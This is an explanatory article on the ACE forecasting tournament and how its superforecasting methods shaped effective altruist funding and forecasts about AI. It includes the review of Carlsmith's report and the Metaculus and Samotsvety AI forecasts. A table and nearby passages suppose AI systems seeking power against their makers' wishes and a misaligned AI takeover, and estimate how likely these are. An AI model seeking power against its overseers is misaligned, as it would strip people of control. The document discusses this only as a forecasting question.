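# How IARPA's ACE forecasting tournament influenced effective altruism and AI forecasting

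## What the ACE tournament found, and why effective altruists took notice

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a program of geopolitical forecasting tournaments called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). It showed that some people are reliably better than others at predicting world events, and the word "superforecaster" comes from it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some effective altruists prioritize risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where decisions depend on guesses about things that have never happened. In the decade after ACE, effective altruists borrowed its methods, funded the psychologist whose team won it, and asked superforecasters about AI.

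### The tournament

Before ACE, that psychologist, Philip Tetlock, was known for finding that experts' predictions often did little better than chance and usually lost to simple extrapolation. He had collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant write-up, *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, the finding alarmed intelligence officials, and IARPA created ACE in response. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder linked to effective altruism.

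IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists two universities (George Mason and Berkeley) and three research firms as prime contractors. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the five competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers came mostly from Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania. Each team recruited its own volunteers and chose its own methods, but all answered the same questions and sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. According to the government case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams competed with one another and with a benchmark, the plain average of a control group's forecasts. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding every university team except Tetlock and Mellers's, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

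The intelligence community chose the questions, about 100 a year. They covered topics such as oil prices, naval clashes in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, and each had an outcome that anyone could check by a set date. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the 199 questions from the first two years, which stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, a review by Paal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the tournament's total at about 500 questions and over a million forecasts.

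IARPA judged the teams by Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. ACE used Brier's original form, which adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no" and so doubles these scores. The scores below are ACE's published figures halved, which puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. ACE also averaged scores over every day a question stayed open, so forecasters who were right early scored better.

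### How the Good Judgment Project won

Mellers and Tetlock ran their entry as a set of experiments. In the first year they randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to receive different kinds of training or none, and to work alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, or in a team.

The training took about 45 minutes (an hour in later accounts). The better of two versions taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. One session at the start of the season improved forecasts for the rest of it, though the gain was modest. Among people working alone in the first year, the average score on forecasts from a question's first week fell from 0.22 to 0.20, where lower is better.

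Team members shared news articles and criticized one another's reasoning on a website. Teams had up to 25 members in the first year and up to 15 in the second, and 12 to 15 became the usual size. Teams were more accurate than people working alone, contrary to the worry that discussion leads to groupthink.

The project became famous for its superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters at the end of the first year. It put these 60 people in five teams of 12. In the second year, their scores averaged 0.125 on forecasts from a question's first week and 0.035 on those from its last, compared with 0.23 and 0.13 for untrained people working alone.

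The last step was aggregation, combining everyone's probabilities into one. The project's best algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with good records and to those who updated often, and less weight to old forecasts. After that it "extremized", pushing the combined probability away from 50%. The reason for doing this is easiest to see in a made-up case. Five people each hold a different piece of evidence for the same conclusion, and each says 70%. Their average is 70%, but a single person who held all five pieces would be surer than that. A standard formula for the correction is

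$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where p is the combined probability and a, a number above 1, sets how hard to push. This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. With a = 2, a combined forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. (The government case study's own illustration, 70% pushed to 90%, takes an a of about 2.6.)

Extremizing helps only if the crowd is too cautious. In the example with a = 2, the score improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens and worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it does not, so extremizing improves the average score only if events the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. It improved scores substantially in ACE, though one expert whom the research group AI Impacts interviewed for its *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* thought later data suggested that this was a fluke.

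*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives rough estimates of the gain from each method. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters added about 10%, training about 10%, and teams or prediction markets about 10%. Better aggregation added 35% over a plain average. The largest measured gain therefore came from combining the forecasts mathematically, although much of ACE's later reputation rests on the superforecasters. The gains from aggregation and from superforecasters overlap, because the aggregation algorithm helped most with ordinary forecasters and little with superforecasters.

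### Margins, and whether the skill was real

According to figures Open Philanthropy quoted from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%. These percentages are reductions in Brier score, so a team that beat a benchmark score of 0.20 by 60% would score 0.08.

The superforecasters kept their lead in their second year, though some specialists whom Tetlock's team consulted had expected them to fall back toward the average. Any top 2% of a large pool will include people who got lucky, but roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters one year's accuracy correlated with the next year's at 0.65. The project also compared the superforecasters with the next 3%, who had just missed the cut. Both groups had done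 far better than average in the first year, and over the next two years the superforecasters pulled further ahead.

However, that comparison combines the effects of several differences. Superforecasters were given a flattering title, grouped with each other, and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. AI Impacts notes that forecasters who deliberated longer were also more accurate, but according to Paal, the project did not measure how much time each forecaster spent researching the questions. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a reanalysis of the same two years, found that the effects of teams and training on underlying ability shrank, vanished or reversed once the statistical model controlled for extraneous variables.

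A Norwegian tournament helps to separate forecasters' talent from the effects of training and teams. Starting in 2017, the country's defense research establishment put 240 questions to 1,375 people, without training them or forming elite teams. According to the preliminary analysis that Paal describes, the top forecasters outperformed their field by almost exactly as much as the Good Judgment Project's had with their first forecasts. The average horizon was 521 days, about five times ACE's. The finding that holds up best is that people who forecast well on this kind of question go on forecasting well. Whether an hour's training or a good team makes much difference is less certain than the early papers suggested.

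### The claim about intelligence analysts

The most repeated claim about ACE is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified material by 30%. It goes back to a *Washington Post* column of 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius cited a participant in the project, but gave no data, when he wrote that the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for such analysts. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, says that someone leaked the result.

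The study usually cited for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded on the outcomes of events and the price served as the forecast. On 139 questions between the fall of 2013 and the early summer of 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the successor company Good Judgment Inc., point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the study can hardly have been its source. They also acknowledge that the winning method pooled forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. Nobody has published a direct comparison of superforecasters with the analysts.

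*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research funded by Open Philanthropy, describes a deeper problem, which is that the two sides' forecasts were aggregated differently. The project's number came from the best of about twenty algorithms, which Goldstein's team picked after the event (several others came within 2%). The analysts' number came from a market with few trades. When the project's forecasters traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. At least part of the 34.7% is therefore due to the algorithm, and nobody has run the analysts' judgments through the same algorithm to find out how much.

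*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), however, found that the advantage of elite crowds over ordinary ones was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls, even though the ordinary crowds were three times the size. So the choice of forecasters matters, probably more than the choice of platform. But a thinly traded market inside a classified network may perform much worse than the markets in that study.

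Even a clean win over the analysts would be weak evidence about experts in general, because analysts specialize and the questions ranged widely. As Ruhl noted, the market may have included a specialist in the Horn of Africa guessing at the price of the ruble. When technicalities and colleagues looked for studies that directly compared forecasters with domain experts, they found very few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, still unpublished at the time, the forecasters had an edge of about 3%. Tetlock's older work does not provide such a comparison, since its "dilettantes" were experts working outside their own specialty. The reviewers remained very confident that good forecasters beat the public and simple statistical models, but they doubted the stronger claim that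 forecasters beat experts. They gave a 40% probability that in complex fields such as machine learning, expertise helps enough that it would be better to recruit specialists who like forecasting. Warren Hatch, the head of Good Judgment Inc., replied that most of the studies they reviewed did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts.

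### What ACE did not test

ACE's questions had to resolve while the program was running. They typically did so within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. Tetlock's earlier research had found that expert accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, and he wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The Norwegian results extend the range to about a year and a half, still far short of the decades covered by debates about AI.

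The tournament could not show how accurate forecasters were about tiny probabilities, for a different reason. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to noticeably affect an average score. If all 500 ACE questions had been about one-in-a-thousand events, only 0.5 of those events would have been expected to occur. Mellers and colleagues checked calibration (whether events given 70% happen 70% of the time) by sorting forecasts into bins about five points wide, which is too wide to separate 1% from 0.1%. They found that calibration was worst among forecasts of 100%, and that those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

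ACE's questions were also limited to news that an attentive reader could follow. They covered wars, elections, treaties and prices, and people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. But ACE did not test whether the same people could judge a technical field, where the question itself may be hard to understand.

### Why effective altruists took notice

Effective altruists compare causes by how much good they expect a given sum of money to do. For risks such as a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, this requires estimating the probability of an event with little or no precedent. ACE's forecasters estimated probabilities, and the tournament had measured their accuracy. Their methods looked teachable, and they also looked cheap because the volunteers received at most $250 a year. Open Philanthropy justified a 2016 grant to Tetlock in the movement's standard terms,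 calling the work important, neglected and tractable.

The story that amateurs had beaten intelligence analysts surely helped draw effective altruists' attention. Open Philanthropy repeated it in that write-up, but was careful to attribute the 30% figure to "one news article". By 2022 Stephen Clare, commenting on the Arb review, thought it plausible that the belief that generalist forecasters are better on almost any question had become "too much of a community shibboleth".

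Effective altruism also had a personal link to ACE that predated the tournament's results. Jason Matheny, who started ACE at IARPA and was its first program manager, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on existential risk. In 2007 he had published a paper on the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk of human extinction. ACE's official purpose was to improve intelligence forecasts, but Matheny already shared the concerns of the people who later adopted its methods. He became IARPA's director in 2015. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that works on AI policy with funding from Open Philanthropy and later ran its own forecasting tournament, Foretell. He became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022.

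## Open Philanthropy as funder and customer of superforecasting

Open Philanthropy began funding Tetlock's research in 2016 and later bought forecasts from superforecasters. The first grant was unrelated to AI, but by the 2020s most of the money was going to forecasts of catastrophic risks, mainly AI.

### The grants

In December 2015 Tetlock posted on Twitter about the Alpha Pundit Challenge, his plan to turn prominent pundits' vague predictions into numbers. Open Philanthropy contacted him, and in March 2016 it gave the University of Pennsylvania $500,000 for his work on forecasting, with no further conditions. Tetlock also wanted to run tournaments in which experts on both sides of a dispute, such as the one over the Affordable Care Act, would write and answer forecasting questions about it. He hoped both projects would make political debate less polarized, since a pundit who has named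 a probability is easier to hold to account. Open Philanthropy said it would consider the work a moderate success if it had an influence like the one Nate Silver has had on election coverage.

Open Philanthropy's staff called the grant speculative. Tetlock had little time for the projects, nobody involved had much experience running a large public-facing one, and other funders might have paid anyway (one had already given $200,000). The staff also recorded a 50% chance that by the end of 2016 the Alpha Pundit Challenge, or something like it, would have converted at least five more predictions into numbers. A 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens, so this one could not show skill, but the funder was trying out the method it was paying for.

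Open Philanthropy made its second grant, of $1.3 million, in 2017 and added $250,000 in 2019. The grant was for Tetlock, Mellers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to develop an online system for collaborative reasoning. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017), one aim was to find "super analysts", people unusually good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, much as forecasting tournaments had found superforecasters.

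The first two grants did not deal with the short range of ACE's questions, but the third did. In October 2021 Tetlock's team received $275,000 to plan a large forecasting tournament. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*, the tournament would improve understanding of forecasts about "distant and sometimes hard-to-define events". The following year Tetlock and others founded a nonprofit, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), to do this kind of research. Open Philanthropy began supporting FRI in December 2022 with two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years, and this time gave reducing existential risk as one of the purposes. It granted another $10.1 million over three years in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates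 of those risks, and a search for early warning signals.

Together with three smaller grants to FRI, these grants total about $19 million, nearly 90% of it for FRI. Open Philanthropy also gave about $11.9 million to Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Most of that paid for developing the site, and $100,000 went to a tournament on AI.

### A forecasting program, for two years

In *New Grantmaking Program*, Benjamin Tereick (2024) announced that Open Philanthropy had created a separate program for forecasting grants, which its AI governance team used to handle. The program had two full-time staff. These staff also ran the organization's internal forecasting, since its grantmakers often predict how their grants will turn out. Open Philanthropy justified the program partly by citing Tetlock's findings on selecting and training forecasters and aggregating their answers. Tereick acknowledged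 that the team did not yet know which kind of project was most promising.

The program's last big initiative focused on replacing human forecasters with AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, written mainly by Tereick and a colleague, offered $8–10 million for AI systems that forecast or help people reason soundly. They expected AI forecasters to soon match or beat the best superforecasters and cost far less. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably fund fewer proposals than planned.

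The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. It still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for AI, so forecasting is again partly funded as AI work, as it was before 2024.

### The review of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy's most direct use of superforecasters on AI was to check its own research. Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts, had written a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own forecasts.

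Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true. The superforecasters' figures are from their final round, in May 2023.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 80% |
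| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
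| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall probability as stated** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the world would face strong incentives to build dangerous systems that are hard to make safe. Their first three answers multiply to 42% and his to 21%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what would happen after that. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 25% chance of catastrophe and theirs imply 0.5%.

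The superforecasters' stated overall figure is five times the product of their six answers. This can happen even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people forecast an event that requires two steps. Ann says 90% for the first step and 20% for the second, Ben says 20% and 90%, and Cal says 20% for both. Their overall probabilities are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median is 18%. But the median answer for each step is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%. If Cal says 90% for both steps instead, the product of the medians rises to 81%, while the median overall probability is still 18%.

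Good Judgment aggregated forecasts this way, taking the median of everyone's latest forecast separately for each question, including the one about the overall probability. It did not use the weighting and extremizing from ACE. Extremizing with a = 2 would have turned 1% into 0.01%. No questions about AI catastrophes have resolved, so there is no data to test whether that would be an improvement.

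The individual forecasts from the first round, in September 2022, show how much the estimate depends on how answers are combined. Working alone, 21 superforecasters answered the questions, and 20 gave a usable number for every premise. The medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9%, but the median of the overall probabilities they stated was 0.3%, so the gap was reversed in this round. Multiplying each person's six answers gives a median of about 0.14% and an average of about 1.5%. Two people, at roughly 8% and 16%, account for four-fifths of that average. The same answers can therefore yield estimates from 0.14% to 1.5%, a wider spread than the fivefold difference between Carlsmith's headline figure and the superforecasters'.

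Some forecasters' overall probabilities also didn't match their answers on the individual premises. One gave six answers that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall probability of 15%. Another's answers multiply to 0.007%, but their overall probability was 5%. They may have made mistakes or distrusted the format. The survey included a question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the worry that splitting an event into many steps makes the total too low because people give each step too low a probability.

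Reviewers seem to have interpreted the sixth premise differently. Nine of the 21 thought it at least 95% likely that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, eight put it at 20% or less, and the other four were in between. With so few in the middle, a small change in the group's membership could move the median a long way. The median fell from 76.5% in the first round to 40% in the last. The ten reviewers whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts also disagreed, giving overall probabilities from zero to 15%.

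After the first round, the superforecasters discussed the questions on a shared platform, as their predecessors had in ACE, and others joined them. The median overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. The increase could be due to the discussion, the new members, or eight months of AI news, including the release of ChatGPT.

The superforecasters also answered simpler questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They gave a 12% chance that it would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If it did exist by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than double the 1% from the six-premise version. The two estimates are compatible because the later deadline allows another 130 years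 for such a catastrophe to happen. The 2.4% is also a product of medians, so it has the same weakness as the 1%. Someone could quote either 1% or 6% as "the superforecasters' estimate" of AI risk, but the 6% assumes that AGI exists by 2070.

Carlsmith moved a little toward the superforecasters' view. Few of their written arguments changed his mind, and he was unsure how far to defer to their forecasts alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

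The second reason is the strongest, since ACE had tested neither forecasts over decades nor probabilities this small. Later evidence on shorter-term questions about AI supports his caution. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that new models were reaching benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, much faster than most superforecasters or domain experts had predicted, and that the domain experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters over the previous couple of years. But the third reason would justify ignoring almost any group that disagreed with him, unless he had expected less disagreement than there was.

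The forecast does not seem to have reduced the funder's concern about AI either. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Berger. Effective altruists usually reason that even a 1% chance of losing humanity's future justifies spending very large sums, so the forecast might have changed little even if everyone at Open Philanthropy had believed it.

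### The dispute over what the money bought

Soon after the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) argued that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible gains. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction-market site, for about a year, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting useful. He accepted that funders should sometimes back long shots, but thought this obliged them to stop when the long shots failed. Other effective altruist spending had produced visible results, such as getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saving about 200,000 lives from malaria. He knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

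He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay forecasters to answer important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and tools. He gave a cultural explanation, that forecasting is a game that suits effective altruists and that moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge.

Abramovitch's $100 million is a rough total. The grants to Tetlock's projects and Metaculus, together with the Carlsmith review, come to about $31 million, but he also counted other recipients and investments in companies. He wrote that FRI had received tens of millions of dollars, but Open Philanthropy's grants to it total less than $17 million. He also listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, among the recipients of millions. He accepted a correction from one of its members, who said it had received no such sum and was funded mainly by paid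 projects. His main question does not depend on the exact total, since $31 million should also have produced results.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that it had, but that much of the evidence was confidential. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and helped with research at American and British government agencies. Prominent reports on AI cite its work. He thought FRI should be compared with think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure.

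Rosenberg said that an FRI tournament had partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. Someone had told FRI this, and outsiders can partly check it because the published call cites the tournament. Forecasters in the tournament predicted that AI would reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects on the world.

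That decision can be linked to a forecast, which is more than Abramovitch conceded. But the funder was taking advice from its own grantee about what to fund next, and the decision does not show whether the new benchmarks improved anything. FRI has mostly shared the details of the confidential cases with its funders and left them to judge the value. Its largest known funder then closed its forecasting fund but kept making forecasting grants, so either side could cite the funder's actions as support.

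One critic noted that superforecasters in FRI's tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI very low, and suggested that advice based on their forecasts might have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. He conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI progress, which they often underestimated. He thought documenting this was useful, but said it would be much more helpful to know whose forecasts to trust.

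Several people who work in forecasting agreed with part of the criticism. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, himself a superforecaster, thought that effective altruists were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified. He knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, and saw more promise in what organizations learn from writing good questions and bringing disagreements into the open. On the forum LessWrong, Abramovitch said his criticism was mostly of forecasting in Tetlock's style, where many people each spend a little time on a well-defined question. A commenter who runs yearly surveys of AI forecasts agreed that the record of this style so far "isn't great". He preferred long studies by a few people, which he valued more for new ways of thinking about a problem than for their numbers. He expected Tetlock's methods to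 become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because there will be clearer trends to extrapolate and more questions that resolve soon.

Another commenter said that Rosenberg's defense had little substance apart from its arguments about AI, and that FRI should therefore compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed. He wrote that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting, and that people should judge FRI mostly on that work.

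## AI Impacts, Metaculus and Samotsvety, and the AI forecasters that followed

Much of the early thinking about what ACE meant for AI came from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. In 2019 one of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewed the Good Judgment Project's results for lessons that AI forecasters could use. AI Impacts listed 15 things associated with accuracy, in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance "in the same broad domain" came first, and subject expertise came sixth, just above the hour of training.

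The top item on that list was little use for forecasting AI, because hardly anyone in 2019 had a record of scored forecasts about AI. Kokotajlo warned that ACE's evidence might not apply to technology or to longer periods. A superforecaster he interviewed guessed that it was fairly easy to predict that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, but very hard to predict the appearance of new technologies.

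Kokotajlo recommended copying the project's methods anyway. They seemed to him to be general ways of finding the truth, partly because skill had carried over from one ACE topic to another. He also thought they would be useful even if they worked only in the short run. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead had been more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, and 300 days' warning of an important AI milestone would be much more useful than 100.

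Kokotajlo most wanted AI Impacts to use the "outside view" more, starting from base rates and then adjusting for the case at hand. Trained forecasters in the project had tagged their explanations with the lessons they were using, and forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had Brier scores about a third lower than those with the next-best tag. He cautioned that questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier.

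Advanced AI has no obvious comparison class. People will expect gradual change if they compare it with earlier software, but an upheaval if they compare it with the industrial revolution. AI Impacts quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and thinks a good theory of the causes works better in such cases. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be true of some questions about AI.

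### Surveys without track records

ACE had little influence on AI Impacts' best-known work, a survey of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team received answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

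Unlike the Good Judgment Project, Grace's team selected people by their publications rather than their scores, asked them only once, and weighted them equally. For most questions about timing, each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

The results show how much such answers can depend on wording. The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap may come from the wording. On the task question alone, people who named a year for a given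 probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

ACE's forecasters also made mistakes like these, but their questions resolved within months and the mistakes lowered their scores. Most of the survey's big questions will not resolve for years. It also includes 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. But each respondent answered only four, which is too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The survey measures what AI researchers believe, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating it as a reliable guide to what will happen.

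### Metaculus

Metaculus went online in 2015, the year ACE ended. Its founders included the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who had also helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. Anyone can join. Many of the questions are about science and technology, and some will not resolve for decades. Kokotajlo once used the site to estimate the chance of human extinction from each of several causes, and noticed that his answers would add up to more than 100%. He had to lower them all, and thought he would have missed the mistake if he had not written down numbers.

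Metaculus's main forecast, the Community Prediction, is the median of all users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Unlike the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm, it gives no extra weight to forecasters with good track records. For some years the site also published the Metaculus Prediction, which took track records into account.

The clearest example of ACE's idea of an elite group of forecasters is the Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus pays to work on particular projects. Metaculus chooses people with excellent records on the site who also explain their forecasts clearly. Its criteria have included a score in the top 2% of users, the same cutoff the Good Judgment Project used for superforecasters.

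In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions about outcomes between six months and more than six years away. The questions covered benchmark performance, computing power, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly, and Javier Prieto analyzed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023).

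Prieto checked for bias by testing whether the true values fell above the forecasts' medians about as often as below them. They did across all the questions combined, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications, and these errors canceled out. Forecasters may also have slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could be chance.

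Prieto was wary of concluding that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect but has less effect outside them, even though this pattern would fit that conclusion. One computing question was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts came due before the release of ChatGPT or soon after it.

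The forecasts were not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the whole allowed range gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. The actual result fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than it fell between the 10th percentile and the median, although with well-calibrated forecasts it would fall in the second region four times as often.

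Accuracy did not noticeably fall with longer horizons, at least up to about two years, or with fewer forecasters. The choice of forecasters may have mattered more. In a smaller series that began in late 2019, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77, but that average covers only 11 questions, which were different ones. On this evidence, opening the questions to a crowd and adding prizes was not enough to reproduce ACE's success when the questions were about AI.

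### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters, named after a Soviet pop group, that formed in 2020. Three of its early members, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, competed together on Foretell, the tournament run by Jason Matheny's think tank. Foretell's questions dealt with technology and security, so they were closer to AI policy than most of ACE's. The site later became INFER and now belongs to RAND.

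Samotsvety said it won by an "absolutely obscene margin", with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the next-best team's. A relative score compares a forecaster with others who answered the same questions. Samotsvety kept ACE's scoring and teamwork largely unchanged, but its members chose one another and often their own subjects. Yagudin also helped write the Arb review that cast doubt on the claim that good forecasters beat experts.

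In 2022 the team discussed Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters to review. Almost everyone on the team gave at least a 5% chance that such AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%, although Lifland had expected a lot of skepticism. The superforecasters' final figure for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was 1%.

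That September Lifland published the team's combined forecasts on several questions about AI:

- a 32% chance of AGI being developed in the next 20 years
- an 81% chance of "transformative AI" by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe
- a 25% chance of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe"

Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. "APS" is Carlsmith's label for the highly capable systems that can plan in his first premise. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, much lower than Samotsvety's forecast for nearly the same period.

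In January 2023 the team met again and defined AGI more concretely, as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. In such a test, the judges try their best to identify the machine while the human contestants try to prove they are human. Samotsvety's combined forecast was a 10% chance that someone would develop AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041.

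So two groups with excellent records on short-run questions disagreed widely about AI, and those records don't show which group was right. Neither group was a random sample of good forecasters. Samotsvety had more experience with questions about technology, but several of its members were active effective altruists who had read the same arguments about AI risk, and people who choose their own teammates may end up with colleagues who already agree with them.

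Lifland, who came to rank first on the all-time leaderboard of the former Foretell site, later moved from estimating probabilities to writing a scenario. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo (who had by then joined and left OpenAI), the blogger Scott Alexander and two others. It describes, month by month, a future in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and soon far surpass humans.

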